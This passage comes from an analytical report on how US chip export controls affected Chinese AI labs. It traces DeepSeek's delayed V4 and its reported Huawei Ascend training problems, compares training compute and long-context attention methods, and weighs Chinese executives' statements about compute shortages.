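The lower figure is close to Amodei's guess and within the 2024 interval. The higher one is well above that interval, but within the 2025 range and below MIRI's estimates. The later research therefore makes it easier to believe that V3 was on trend, even if it was as good as Sonnet. But this is a weak test, because almost any new model would fit a range of 1-fold to 50-fold.

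### What each side expected to happen next

If V3 was on trend, it gave no reason to expect Chinese labs to keep improving faster than American ones. The two sides still had very different expectations for the next two years.

| Source | Prediction | When, or on what condition |
|---|---|---|
| Brookings | Scarcity leads more Chinese labs to efficient methods, and China also learns to make leading chips | No date |
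| Zhang | Chinese companies' innovations let them challenge the US technology giants | No date |
| ChinaTalk | The controls start to hurt when Chinese data centres need upgrading or expanding, and limit inference for users even if training runs stay small | Leading Chinese models suffer if the next generation needs 100,000 chips |
| CSIS | The controls hurt most as compute grows tenfold, a hundredfold and a thousandfold | Washington limits smuggling and Huawei can't replace Nvidia |
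| Institute for Progress | Another 1.3 million H20s would greatly speed up Chinese AI | If the sale went ahead; Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025 |
| Amodei | US companies soon match DeepSeek's savings, and their lead in chips grows greatly with the next clusters | Several US companies have millions of chips by 2026–27 |

Amodei made the most specific predictions. He expected labs to spend more on reinforcement learning, which would soon end the period in which several companies could make a good reasoning model cheaply. If he was right, Chinese labs should have found it harder to match o1's successors than o1 itself.

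The predictions of Brookings and Zhang are harder to test because they have no dates, but they imply that tighter controls should not lengthen the lag. Allen, Heim and Amodei expected the chip shortage to worsen and hold back Chinese models. The shortage could worsen without lengthening the lag if Chinese labs compensated with better methods or by copying American models. That would count against Allen and Amodei, but it would not show that scarcity had made the Chinese labs more inventive.

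## From R1 to V4: blocked chips, Huawei hardware and a late model

DeepSeek released V3 seven months after V2, but took another sixteen months to release a preview of V4, on 24 April 2026. Until then it published only improved versions of its older models, the most important being V3.2 in late 2025. Allen and Heim had predicted that the chip controls would hurt after a delay, so the harm should show up in this period. Problems with chips did delay DeepSeek, but some of them arose because the Chinese government wanted it to use Huawei's chips.

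### Chip sales that needed two governments' approval

In April 2025 Washington told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 in China. The H20 was the last strong AI chip the company could sell there freely, and Nvidia expected to write off up to $5.5 billion. The block lasted about three months. In July Nvidia announced that the government would grant licences, and in August the company agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from these sales.

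By then Beijing also objected to the H20. It opened a security review of the chip, and Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) mentions an August warning to Chinese AI companies to avoid it over security and quality concerns.

The H200, which has the H100's processing power and more memory, ran into the same problem. In January 2026 the US government began to consider licences for it case by case, with a 25 per cent charge on sales. But Beijing had advised companies to buy foreign chips only when necessary, according to *DeepSeek made its upcoming 4.0 model available for performance testing*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. By mid-2026 few if any H200s had reached Chinese buyers, and US rules alone can't explain the shortage after January.

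The H20 block seems to have affected DeepSeek quickly. TechNode's *DeepSeek AI model faces delays amid US chip export restrictions* (2025) relayed a report by The Information that the shortage had delayed R2, the expected successor to R1, and was making R1 harder to deploy because many users ran it on H20s. The effect on R1 is easier to believe, since the H20 is slow at training but good at inference. But reinforcement learning spends much of its time generating text, so a lack of H20s could have slowed R2 as well. The report also said that Liang Wenfeng was dissatisfied with R2's performance, a reason for the delay unrelated to chips. DeepSeek later released V4 without ever releasing an R2.

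### The failed training run of mid-2025

The best-known explanation for the delay appeared in the Financial Times on 14 August 2025. In *Upcoming DeepSeek AI model failed to train using Huawei's chips*, Olcott and Wu (2025) cited three unnamed people who said the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend chips after R1. Technical problems kept interrupting R2's training on them, which these people called the main reason for the delay. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training and planned to use Huawei's chips for inference. According to The Decoder's summary of the story, *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*, DeepSeek couldn't complete a successful run even with Huawei engineers on site.

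ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* (2026) translated a similar account that the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr published in April 2026. The 36Kr reporter attributed V4's lateness to moving DeepSeek's training software from Nvidia to Ascend, and to changes in how the company made decisions. She also reported a "relatively serious" training failure in mid-2025. One insider said DeepSeek had to adapt to different chips at the time, that staff disagreed about the direction of training, and that Liang had made demands that were hard to reconcile with the practical work.

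The two accounts agree on the date and on the move to Ascend, but they may come from some of the same people. The insider quoted by 36Kr does not explicitly say that the failed run was on Ascend chips. Neither account explains whether the machines crashed, the run was too slow or the model came out badly.

DeepSeek has confirmed none of this. Its technical paper *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a different problem. The error sometimes jumped during V4's training, and going back to an earlier saved state helped only for a while. The engineers traced the jumps to extreme values in the expert layers, which the router seemed to make worse. They capped those values. Whenever the error jumped, they also had the router choose experts using slightly older parameters, which slowed training by about 20 per cent while it was in use. By contrast, DeepSeek said it never had to go back to an earlier saved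 state when training V3.

DeepSeek gives no dates for these jumps, so outsiders can't tell whether they were connected to the failure in mid-2025. But they came from the model's design and could have happened on any chip. A lab attempting its first model with more than a trillion parameters could easily lose months for reasons unrelated to Huawei's hardware.

Money and staff may also have played a part. 36Kr's sources said DeepSeek had put off work on image-generation models because it was short of compute and cash. They said it had opened itself to outside investors in April 2026 to pay for larger models and keep its best people. The Shanghai news site The Paper reported that core staff had left for Tencent, ByteDance, Xiaomi and the driverless-car company DeepRoute.ai.

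| Suggested cause of the delay | Source | Link to the US chip controls |
|---|---|---|
| Shortage of H20s | The Information | Direct |
| Liang's dissatisfaction with R2 | The Information | None stated |
| Technical problems with Ascend | Three people who spoke to the Financial Times | Indirect, through Beijing's push for Chinese chips |
| Moving the training software to Ascend | 36Kr | Indirect, for the same reason |
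| Disagreement about training | One insider quoted by 36Kr | None stated |
| Lack of money | 36Kr's insiders | Slight, since scarce chips cost more |
| Departures | The Paper | None stated |

ChinaTalk thinks DeepSeek bore more of the burden of proving that Chinese chips work than any other Chinese lab, and that this probably caused the failed run and delayed V4 by several months. That seems the best reading of the evidence, though it depends on anonymous sources. If it is right, the controls did slow DeepSeek, but in a way their designers seldom mention. They made Beijing keener on Chinese chips, and Beijing's encouragement then led DeepSeek to use hardware that wasn't ready.

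### How large a training run V4 needed

V4 comes in two sizes, Pro and Flash, both mixtures of experts like V3. Each layer of V4-Pro sends each token to six of 384 experts, plus one that every token uses, so the model activates only 3 per cent of its parameters for each token.

| | V3 | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 284 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| Activated parameters | 37 billion | 13 billion | 49 billion |
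| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 32 trillion | 33 trillion |
| Pre-training FLOP, by the rule of thumb | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Tokens per activated parameter | 400 | about 2,500 | about 670 |

V4-Pro's pre-training was therefore about three times as large as V3's. At Epoch AI's trend of 4.6-fold growth a year, leading training runs would have grown more than sevenfold in those sixteen months. V4-Pro took only about a quarter of the operations Meta had used for Llama 3.1 405B two years earlier. The rule of thumb leaves out post-training, which was more elaborate this time. DeepSeek trained separate specialists in areas such as mathematics, coding and agent work, and then trained a single model to imitate them all.

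At the speed of V3's chips, V4-Pro's final training run would have taken about 7.9 million H800 GPU-hours, or 160 days on the 2,048 chips that trained V3. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had 10,000 H800s, which could have finished the run in about 33 days, though the count is disputed and DeepSeek also needed those chips for other work. Even so, DeepSeek could have done the run on hardware it had probably owned since 2023, so a shortage of chips for that run probably explains little of the sixteen-month delay. A shortage of chips for experiments could explain more.

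V4-Flash is a useful test of how far better methods can replace compute, because its pre-training took about a quarter fewer operations than V3's. DeepSeek compared the pre-trained versions of both V4 models and V3.2, which has the same size and basic design as V3. V4-Flash scored higher than V3.2 on 17 of 24 tests, often by a small margin. On SimpleQA Verified, a test of obscure facts, V3.2 scored 28.3 per cent, V4-Flash 30.1 and V4-Pro 55.2. On BIG-Bench Hard, which tests difficult reasoning, all three scored about 87.

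Better methods and data let DeepSeek match its old model with less compute, but the big improvement in knowledge came only with the bigger model. DeepSeek had already attributed V3.2's narrower knowledge to its smaller training compute. V4-Pro has more total parameters than V4-Flash as well as more training FLOP, and the extra parameters give it more room to store facts. Holding them in memory also takes more chips, which DeepSeek is short of.

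V4-Flash's high number of tokens per parameter suggests that DeepSeek was trying to save compute on inference. Training a small model on so much text takes more compute than training a larger model to the same quality. But the small model then needs less compute every time someone uses it, so the extra training is worthwhile when chips for serving users are scarce.

### How V3.2 and V4 read long texts cheaply

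Most of V4's new methods deal with long texts. In a text of a million tokens, ordinary attention makes a million comparisons per layer for each new token, and the chip stores an entry for every earlier token. Agents that work for hours on a large program produce texts of this length.

V3.2 cut the comparisons by adding a small component, the indexer, which gave each earlier token a rough relevance score using low-precision arithmetic that took little compute. The full attention step then used only the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores. But the indexer still had to score all the earlier tokens, and the chip still had to store them all.

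V4 compresses the text first. In about half of its layers, it merges the entries for every four tokens into one, using weights it learned in training. The indexer scores these merged entries, and the attention step in V4-Pro reads the 1,024 with the highest scores. The other layers merge every 128 tokens into one entry and read all the results, so they don't need an indexer. Merging loses detail, so V4 also keeps the latest 128 tokens uncompressed. For a text of a million tokens, the work at one layer compares as follows.

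| | Ordinary attention | V3.2 | V4-Pro, 4 tokens merged | V4-Pro, 128 tokens merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entries stored for the long text | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 250,000 | about 7,800 |
| Entries the indexer scores | none | 1,000,000 | 250,000 | none |
| Entries the attention step reads | 1,000,000 | 2,048 | 1,152 | about 7,900 |

Averaged over all its layers, V4-Pro stores about 13 per cent as many entries as V3.2. DeepSeek also accounts for the size of each entry, and puts V4-Pro's memory use at 10 per cent of V3.2's. The indexer scores a quarter as many entries in half as many layers, so it does about an eighth of the scoring. DeepSeek estimates that V4-Pro needs 27 per cent of V3.2's operations for each new token at this length. For V4-Flash, its estimates are 10 per cent of the operations and 7 per cent of the memory.

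The 27 per cent applies only to very long texts. In a short conversation attention takes little compute, and V4-Pro needs about a third more operations per token than V3.2 because it activates 49 billion parameters instead of 37 billion. Sparse attention also saved little in pre-training, because DeepSeek began with sequences of about 4,000 tokens and turned it on only when it had lengthened them to 64,000. Like V3's compressed memory, the method mainly saves chips during inference and the long attempts of reinforcement learning.

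DeepSeek also went further in overlapping communication between chips with calculation. V4 divides the experts into small groups, so a chip can calculate with one group while data for the next arrive. On ordinary inference, DeepSeek measured a speed-up of 1.5 to 1.73 times over good software without this overlap. It was also able to drop V3's rule that a token's experts must be in at most four servers. By its calculation, each gigabyte per second of link speed can supply data for 6.1 trillion operations a second, and faster links than that add little. This supports Washington's decision in 2023 to stop relying on interconnect speed as a test, since software can make up for much of the difference in speed.

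### Which chips trained V4

Press reports on the day of V4's release contradicted one another. Fortune (2026) wrote that DeepSeek said it had trained the model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek launches 1.6 trillion parameter V4 on Huawei chips* also said V4 was trained on Ascend chips and so avoided Nvidia's supply chain "entirely", but gave no source. The Reuters story in The Standard (2026) reported that DeepSeek had not disclosed which processors it used. ChinaTalk wrote that V4 was still trained on Nvidia chips.

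DeepSeek's documents don't support the claim that V4 was trained on Huawei's Ascend chips. The model card, DeepSeek (2026), names no training hardware. The technical paper mentions Ascend in connection with one component, a scheme for overlapping computation with data transfer, which the engineers validated on both Nvidia and Huawei chips. They published only the Nvidia version of that code. Huawei had announced that its whole line of Ascend systems could run V4, and some reporters probably took this to mean that V4 was trained on them.

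Hours after the release, Huawei said its chips were used for part of V4-Flash's training, according to Eduardo Baptista of Reuters. The company didn't say which part or how much, and it made no such claim for V4-Pro. Huawei had good reason to advertise a larger role if its chips had played one.

The strongest evidence is still that DePue matched both versions to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. That match concerns only the start of training, so it is compatible with Huawei's statement. DeepSeek probably pre-trained both versions on Blackwells and did some of V4-Flash's post-training on Ascend chips. If so, ChinaTalk was right about Nvidia but wrong to describe DeepSeek as stuck with old Hoppers.

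The unnamed US official who told Reuters about the Blackwells in February also said DeepSeek planned to claim publicly that it had used Huawei's chips (The Standard, *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia sources say*). The official seems to have been wrong, because DeepSeek said nothing about the chips and left others to make the claim.

A training run of this size doesn't need many Blackwells. The B200, a common Blackwell chip, can do about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If 3,000 of them ran at 35 per cent of that maximum, as V3's chips did, they would finish V4-Pro's pre-training in about seven weeks. That is consistent with both The Information's report of several thousand smuggled chips and a rented cluster abroad.

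### What Huawei's chips can and can't do

The Ascend 910C, Huawei's main AI chip in 2025, can do about 750 trillion 16-bit operations a second, roughly three-quarters of the H100's maximum. On that figure alone it should have been able to train R2, but that speed is hard to use in practice. A paper from July 2026 measures this problem in unusual detail.

*SLAI T-Rex* (2026), by a team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, describes further training of both V4 models on 910Cs to make them better at planning problems such as scheduling and transport. DeepSeek did not run this project. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, Huawei took part, and the Shenzhen government said the cluster had at least 1,000 chips.

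With software anyone could download, V4-Pro trained at only 11.67 per cent of the chips' maximum speed. The team's expert work on the software raised this to 34.22 per cent, close to the 35 per cent DeepSeek had achieved with V3. Each Ascend 910C went from about 88 trillion useful operations a second to about 257 trillion, or from about a quarter to three-quarters of the 343 trillion DeepSeek got from each H800. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ, but it suggests how DeepSeek could have struggled in 2025 with hardware whose specifications looked adequate.

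Before these improvements, communication took up 52 per cent of the chips' working time. Most of that went on combining partial results and passing data between groups of layers. Traffic to and from the experts was only a small part, because Huawei uses fast connections to link hundreds of chips into a single system, which it calls a supernode.

Sparse attention was a worse fit. It took about a quarter of the remaining time, more than the main matrix multiplications, and the chip's calculating circuits sat mostly idle while the chip found and moved scattered pieces of data. DeepSeek's method saves operations by skipping most of the text, but a chip that is slow at picking out the rest gains less speed from this. The gains from efficient methods therefore don't fully carry over from one make of chip to another.

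The training raised V4-Pro's average score on planning problems from 70.2 to 77.3 per cent. In November a follow-up, *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026), reported reinforcement learning on V4-Flash with 128 Ascend processors. The model made 256 attempts in each round, half as many as R1-Zero, with a much lower limit on their length. Both projects are small beside a pre-training run. The first used about 10,000 worked examples for its main training stage, and the second used 557 problems. They show that Ascend processors can post-train a very large model, which is roughly what Huawei says it used them to do for V4-Flash, but not that the processors can pre-train one on 33 trillion tokens without failing.

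DeepSeek has been preparing for Huawei's next generation of chips. It gave early access to V4 to Huawei but not to Nvidia or AMD. It also wrote much of V4's low-level code in TileLang, a programming language that isn't tied to Nvidia's software, and stored the experts' parameters as 4-bit numbers. Huawei's Ascend 950 has circuits for 4-bit arithmetic, which Nvidia's Hopper chips lack.

When Huawei announced the first version, the 950PR, in September 2025, it promised 1,000 trillion operations a second at 8 bits and twice that at 4 bits. The 8-bit figure is half that of the H100, which went on sale in 2022. The chip's memory is a greater weakness for serving users. Huawei designed its own because Washington had banned sales of high-bandwidth memory to China in December 2024. It announced a speed of 1.6 terabytes a second, compared with 4 terabytes a second for even the H20.

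Huawei also can't make enough chips. It planned to ship 750,000 of the 950PR in 2026, according to Reuters figures quoted by ChinaTalk. Based on the announced specifications, those chips would equal about 170,000 of Nvidia's B300s for 8-bit work. ChinaTalk calls that one week of American production, adjusted for quality. Capacity's *DeepSeek V4 triggers scramble for Huawei AI chips* (2026) attributed limits on production to the export controls, which also cover chipmaking machines.

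### Too few chips for the users

DeepSeek made its clearest statement about its own shortage of computing power in a footnote to the V4 announcement. ChinaTalk translates it as "Due to constraints on high-end compute, V4-Pro's service throughput is currently limited." DeepSeek expected to cut the model's price substantially once Huawei shipped Ascend 950 supernodes in volume in the second half of 2026.

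The prices fit that explanation. At launch, V4-Pro cost $3.48 per million output tokens, about 12 times as much as V4-Flash at $0.28. But V4-Pro activates only 3.8 times as many parameters and has 5.6 times as many to store. DeepSeek probably charged part of the extra price to limit demand to what the chips could handle.

By November the limits had reached people who used DeepSeek for free. The company told some of them that it lacked the compute to continue long conversations that had been inactive for more than seven days, while others found the cut-off was 72 hours. It cut the maximum input to about 40,000 characters and introduced daily quotas, which some people used up in less than two hours. Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power* (2026) found no official announcement of the policy or end date for it. One user was willing to pay,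 but DeepSeek offered no subscription.

The service had been unreliable for weeks. IT之家's *算力承压* ("Compute under pressure", 2026), a Chinese technology-news report, counted eight interruptions on DeepSeek's status page since the start of October. China National Radio (2026), in an article from the business news service Yicai, counted at least five, including one on 15 October that lasted five hours. Developers who paid for V4.1 Flash, an updated version from September, could reach it 99.46 per cent of the time between August and October, which is equivalent to about 47 hours of downtime a year.

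Demand had risen very fast. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, V4.1 Flash handled 15.8 trillion tokens in a week in mid-September and 59.2 trillion in the week to 15 November, more than any other model. Some of that traffic may have gone to other companies' servers. But few providers could quadruple their capacity in two months, with or without chip controls, and OpenAI had also rationed a popular model when it ran short. The caps are therefore good evidence that DeepSeek lacked chips, but weaker evidence that chip controls caused the shortage. The capped users bring in no revenue, and paying developers kept a separate set of limits.

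The timing suggests a supply problem, since the caps came in the half-year when DeepSeek had expected Huawei's new chips to relieve the shortage. A lack of money is also becoming a less convincing explanation. China National Radio cites reports that DeepSeek raised 105.5 billion yuan, about $15 billion, from nearly 30 investors in October, and that the market expected most of it to go into computing infrastructure. A month was too short to turn that money into working servers. To spend it on Chinese chips, DeepSeek will have to compete with ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent (a new DeepSeek investor). All three rushed to ask Huawei for Ascend 950s within days of V4's release, according to Reuters' *China Tech Firms Scramble for Huawei AI Chips after DeepSeek V4 Launch* (2026).

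## What Chinese labs say about their shortage of compute

Leaders of Chinese labs were talking about a shortage of compute long before DeepSeek's users ran into quotas. They disagree about how serious it is and what it affects, and some have said they had enough chips.

### Liang Wenfeng's estimate in 2024

Liang gave a rare interview to Waves, a sister publication of 36Kr, in July 2024, five months before V3's release. In ChinaTalk's translation, he said that "bans on shipments of advanced chips" were DeepSeek's problem and that money never had been. High-Flyer was paying all of DeepSeek's costs at the time, and he had no plans to raise funds.

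He also estimated how efficiently Chinese labs used the chips they had. Compared with the best labs abroad, he thought the best Chinese ones might need twice the compute because of weaker model designs and training methods, and twice as much again because they learned less from their data:

2 × 2 = 4 times the compute for the same result

Inefficiency is a separate problem from the chip shortage, but it makes the shortage worse. A lab with a tenth of a rival's chips and a quarter of its efficiency has a fortieth of its effective compute. Epoch AI estimates that efficiency improves threefold a year, and at that rate a fourfold gap takes about 15 months to make up. That fits Liang's remark that people usually put China "one or two years" behind. Better methods could therefore have largely closed the lag he described in mid-2024 without any more chips.

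### What DeepSeek admitted about V3.2

DeepSeek made its most specific admission about compute in the conclusion of *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a technical paper from that December. The company wrote that V3.2 knew less about the world than the leading closed models "due to fewer total training FLOPs", and that it planned to use more compute for pre-training next time.

In the introduction to its V3.2 paper, DeepSeek wrote that closed models seemed to be pulling away from open ones. It blamed this on ordinary attention, which needed too much compute for long texts, on open-model developers putting too little compute into post-training, and on open models' agents coping badly with unfamiliar tasks. It called the post-training problem "insufficient computational investment", which could mean a lack of chips, a lack of money or a decision to spend on something else. For V3.2, DeepSeek raised its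 post-training budget to more than 10 per cent of the cost of pre-training. Training R1 had taken about 5 per cent as many GPU-hours as training V3.

V4's results broadly fit what DeepSeek had written about V3.2's knowledge. Only V4-Pro scored much higher than V3.2 on knowledge, and it was both larger and trained with more compute. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, it still trailed Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro.

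### The January 2026 summit in Beijing

Tsinghua University and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) held the AGI-Next summit in Beijing on 10 January 2026. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) is an abridged translation of the speeches and the panel discussion.

Lin Junyang (Justin Lin) led the technical work on Alibaba's Qwen models. He said that US compute might exceed China's by 10 to 100 times, and that OpenAI and others put a huge amount of their compute into research on the next generation of models. For his own team, he said, "just fulfilling delivery requirements already consumes the vast majority of our compute." When the moderator asked how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years, Lin said 20 per cent and called that very optimistic. Bloomberg reported his answer as less than 20 per cent, according to Business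 Today's *‘Stretched thin’* (2026).

If Lin is right about delivery, the gap in research compute is wider than the gap in total compute. A US lab with 100 units of compute that used 40 per cent to serve users, roughly Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic, would have 60 left for research. Lin gave no exact share for delivery, but if a Chinese lab with 10 units used 80 per cent, it would have 2 left. A tenfold gap in total compute would then be a thirtyfold gap in research compute.

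Lin also partly agreed that scarcity makes labs inventive. He said rich labs waste chips, while poor ones have to fit their algorithms and hardware together carefully. He still gave Chinese companies only a one-in-five chance.

Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder, said the gap between Chinese and American models "might still be widening". He argued that China's success with open models gave people a flattering picture of its position because most American models are closed, a reason unrelated to chips. Yao Shunyu, who had moved from OpenAI to Tencent, was more hopeful and called the chances of China producing a leader in AI "quite high". He named chip production and software as the main obstacles to more compute, but thought China's shortage of people willing to take big risks in research mattered more.

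### Tencent's changing answers

Tencent is the best source of statements that a Chinese lab has enough chips for training. On 14 May 2025, a month after Washington restricted the H20, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that the company had enough high-end chips to keep training models "for a few more generations". According to Sun (2025), of the business site TMTPOST, he said Tencent was moving away from the American belief that training clusters must keep growing. He was less confident about inference, where demand for chips was still rising. In August he repeated that Tencent had enough chips for training, Li (2025) reported in *Tencent Says It Has Enough AI Chip Stockpile for Models*.

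By 13 November 2025 Lau was describing a shortage, though only for customers. He said Tencent had enough chips for its own use, but that its cloud business, which rents computing power to other companies, would be growing faster if it could get more. When chips were scarce, Tencent met its own needs first. Sun's *Tencent Says It Has Sufficient GPUs for HunYuan Model* reports that an analyst had asked whether the company was investing too timidly in AI, so Lau had a reason both to blame suppliers for low spending and to insist that Tencent's own models weren't suffering.

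A year later, the shortage was affecting Tencent's models too. In November 2026 the company said its next model would be late and that development would slow, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026). Alibaba said its cloud growth would slow over the coming year and not return to its earlier pace until 2028. In *Jensen Huang is back*, Kok, Yew and Ng (2026) connect these warnings with new US rules on chips and overseas data centres.

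Within 18 months, Tencent went from having enough chips for several generations of models to delaying one. Allen and Heim had predicted something like this. They expected old stocks of chips to hide the effect of the controls until labs needed to expand. But the US had tightened its rules again before Tencent announced the delay, so it's hard to say how much the earlier controls contributed.

### Private conversations and a leaked meeting

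Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, visited most of the leading Chinese labs in spring 2026. In *Notes from inside China's AI labs*, he describes "desperation for more Nvidia chips". He found that the shortage was holding everyone back, and thought the labs would obviously buy more if they could. Researchers spoke well of Huawei's chips for inference, but Nvidia's remained the standard for training.

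Lambert mostly talked to researchers off the record, so they had less reason to tailor their answers to investors or officials. But readers can't tell who said what, or how large any lab's shortage was. In the comments, a reader who claimed to work at one of the labs disputed Lambert's account of lab culture, but not what he wrote about chips.

Liang spoke to prospective investors in May 2026, while DeepSeek was raising 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion) in its first outside funding round. A transcript leaked on 23 July, according to Trivium China's *Leaked DeepSeek transcript lays bare China’s compute bottleneck* (2026), but neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed it. Zhang Yushuo's Yicai article *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* quotes minutes in which Liang says that all the differences from the US in talent, models and applications come down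 to computing power. Liang put DeepSeek 12 to 18 months behind the leading US companies, with about a twentieth of their compute.

Those two figures are at least compatible. To make up a twentyfold deficit in 12 to 18 months, a lab has to increase its effective compute 7- to 20-fold a year. If its stock of chips grows at the trend rate of 4.6-fold, its methods need to become 1.6 to 4.3 times as efficient each year, which is in the range of most of the lower estimates of such progress.

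According to the minutes, DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous two months. That implies it had fewer than 10,000 earlier in the year. SemiAnalysis's widely quoted count from January 2025 comes to about 24,500 H100s, even excluding the old A100s and counting each H20 as less than a sixth of an H100. If the minutes are genuine, that count was probably too high, or many of the chips belonged to High-Flyer's trading business. A company with smuggled chips would also have a reason to leave them out of its total.

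Liang was less consistent about what else DeepSeek lacked. In the version Momentum Works published as *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting* (2026), he says the company can't afford as much high-quality labelled data as US labs buy, and half of its core researchers are labelling data themselves. Two answers later, he says the limit on this work is time, and that neither money nor chips would speed it up.

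### Which kind of compute is short

The statements are easier to compare when sorted by what the compute is for.

| Use of compute | Said to be short | Said to be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | DeepSeek on V3.2, December 2025; Liang, May 2026; labs Lambert visited, spring 2026 | Tencent, May to November 2025 |
| Experiments | Lin, January 2026 | Liang on early-stage research, May 2026 |
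| Serving users | Tencent's cloud business, November 2025; DeepSeek on V4-Pro, April 2026 | Tencent for its own products, November 2025 |

Lin and Liang disagree directly about how much experiments depend on compute. Lin thinks American labs gain a great deal from the compute they put into new research. Liang told investors that exploratory work on continual learning, which means getting a model to keep learning after its training, needs very few chips and depends mostly on ideas. They may both be right, because trying out an idea on a small model takes little compute, but checking whether it still works on a large one, as DeepSeek did with 8-bit training, takes a lot.

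Whether the chip shortage hurts research or sales also depends on which uses of compute a company prioritizes. Lin's team at Alibaba met its delivery commitments and had little compute left for research, while Tencent put its own work first and kept cloud customers waiting.

Epoch AI's best guess, in *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* (2026), is that Chinese labs often use domestic chips for inference but rarely for pre-training large models. Z.ai has advertised an image model that it trained entirely on domestic chips, but that is an exception. If Epoch AI is right, large training runs still depend on Nvidia's chips, and using domestic chips to serve users frees Nvidia chips for training.

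### Whether to believe them

Most of the speakers had something to gain. Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening* (2026) reports that, after the January summit, one analyst suggested the executives were really lobbying Beijing to let them buy H200s. The timing fits, because Beijing was reportedly about to approve the imports. But Tang blamed closed models and Yao said risk-taking mattered more than chips, which are poor arguments for buying more chips. Even if the executives were lobbying, companies have little reason to lobby for chips they don't want, so this would support the claim of a shortage, though not any particular figure for it.

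Liang was raising money in May 2026, so it suited him to tell potential funders that a shortage of computing power explained DeepSeek's whole gap with the US. Yan Junjie, the founder of MiniMax, may have been making excuses when he gave the company's new model, M4, a score of 50 out of 100 at its own event in Shanghai on 6 December 2026 and said limited compute had been the biggest constraint on building it. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) reports that he also claimed a 55-fold rise in the model's overall efficiency in two months. It is unclear what that figure measures. If it referred to the compute needed to train a model of a given quality, MiniMax would hardly have been short of compute any more.

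Other speakers had reasons to hide a shortage. Zhipu and MiniMax had raised more than $1 billion between them on the stock market in the week of the summit, so Tang was telling new shareholders that his industry might be falling further behind. In June 2025, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, said China could shrug off the controls with open-source designs and better ways of packaging chips together (Lim, 2025, *China can shrug off U.S. tech controls*). Huawei sells the alternative to Nvidia's chips, so his confidence is about as weak a piece of evidence as Jensen Huang's opinion that the controls had failed.

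DeepSeek's remark about V3.2 is the most credible of these statements. It made DeepSeek's own product look worse, it concerned a specific weakness that others could measure, and the later models behaved roughly as it implied. Lambert's notes are the next most credible. They are vague about amounts, but researchers at competing labs told a foreign visitor much the same thing.

Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), based on a visit to China's main AI conference that July, gives a calmer account, describing the scarcity as "a managed condition rather than a crisis". The labs still wanted more advanced chips but had reorganised their work around not having them. One drawback was that engineers had to spend time adapting models to Chinese hardware, which counts of chips or FLOP don't include. Four months after the conference, Tencent announced that its model would be late, which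 may mean that the labs were managing the shortage less well than it had seemed.

### Chips or money

A lab that says it lacks compute may simply lack money. Compute is limited by whichever runs out first:

chips bought = the smaller of (budget ÷ price) and (chips on sale)

A lab's complaint that it lacks money can still be an effect of chip controls. Suppose a lab has $1 billion and each chip, including its share of a server, costs $50,000. The lab can afford 20,000 chips. If only 10,000 are on sale, the supply of chips is what limits the lab, and half its money goes unspent. Now suppose smugglers offer more chips at $100,000 each. The lab buys 10,000 legal chips and 5,000 smuggled ones, and has no money left. Its managers could truthfully tell investors that they need more money, but without the controls the same budget would have bought 5,000 more chips.

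Buyers' behaviour is a better guide than their statements.

| What to look at | If money is short | If chips are short | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budgets for chips | Companies spend them in full | Some of the money goes unspent | Tencent missed its spending target for 2025 |
| Chips that US rules allow | Some stay unsold | Companies buy all they can get | Few H200s reached China by mid-2026, but Beijing discouraged buying them |
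| Restricted chips | Little demand, even at list price | Companies pay above list price and take legal risks | Large companies reportedly bought restricted B300s |

Tencent's underspending is the clearest sign of a chip shortage. Its capital spending fell by 24 per cent from a year earlier to 13 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2025, and Trivium China's *Tencent blames chip supply for lower AI spending* (2025) reports that the company gave up on its target for the year. Spending that quarter was about 7 per cent of revenue, against a target in the low teens. Tencent made a profit of 63 billion yuan in the same quarter, so it could have afforded far more. Caution may explain some of the fall, and the figure may leave out chips that Tencent rented instead of buying.

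The unsold H200s are weak evidence that Chinese companies lack money, because their government tells them to avoid foreign chips and they may comply even if they can afford them. The B300 evidence is easier to interpret. ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026) summarises a June 2026 report by the Chinese technology site Leiphone that big companies were increasingly buying B300s directly, without middlemen. A company that was merely short of money would have little reason to break export rules to buy some of Nvidia's most expensive chips.

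Alibaba doesn't act as if it is running out of money either. In May 2026 its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said it would probably spend "far, far" more on AI than planned, although it had just made its first operating loss since 2021, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba, Tencent Investors Look Past Slow Growth to AI Potential* (2026).

DeepSeek's case is less clear. The minutes of the May meeting have Liang saying that the largest models now activate about 800 billion parameters for each token, and that DeepSeek couldn't afford to train one even if it spent all its new funding on compute. The rule of thumb gives a rough check. With as much text as V4-Pro, 33 trillion tokens, such a model would need:

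6 × 800 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP

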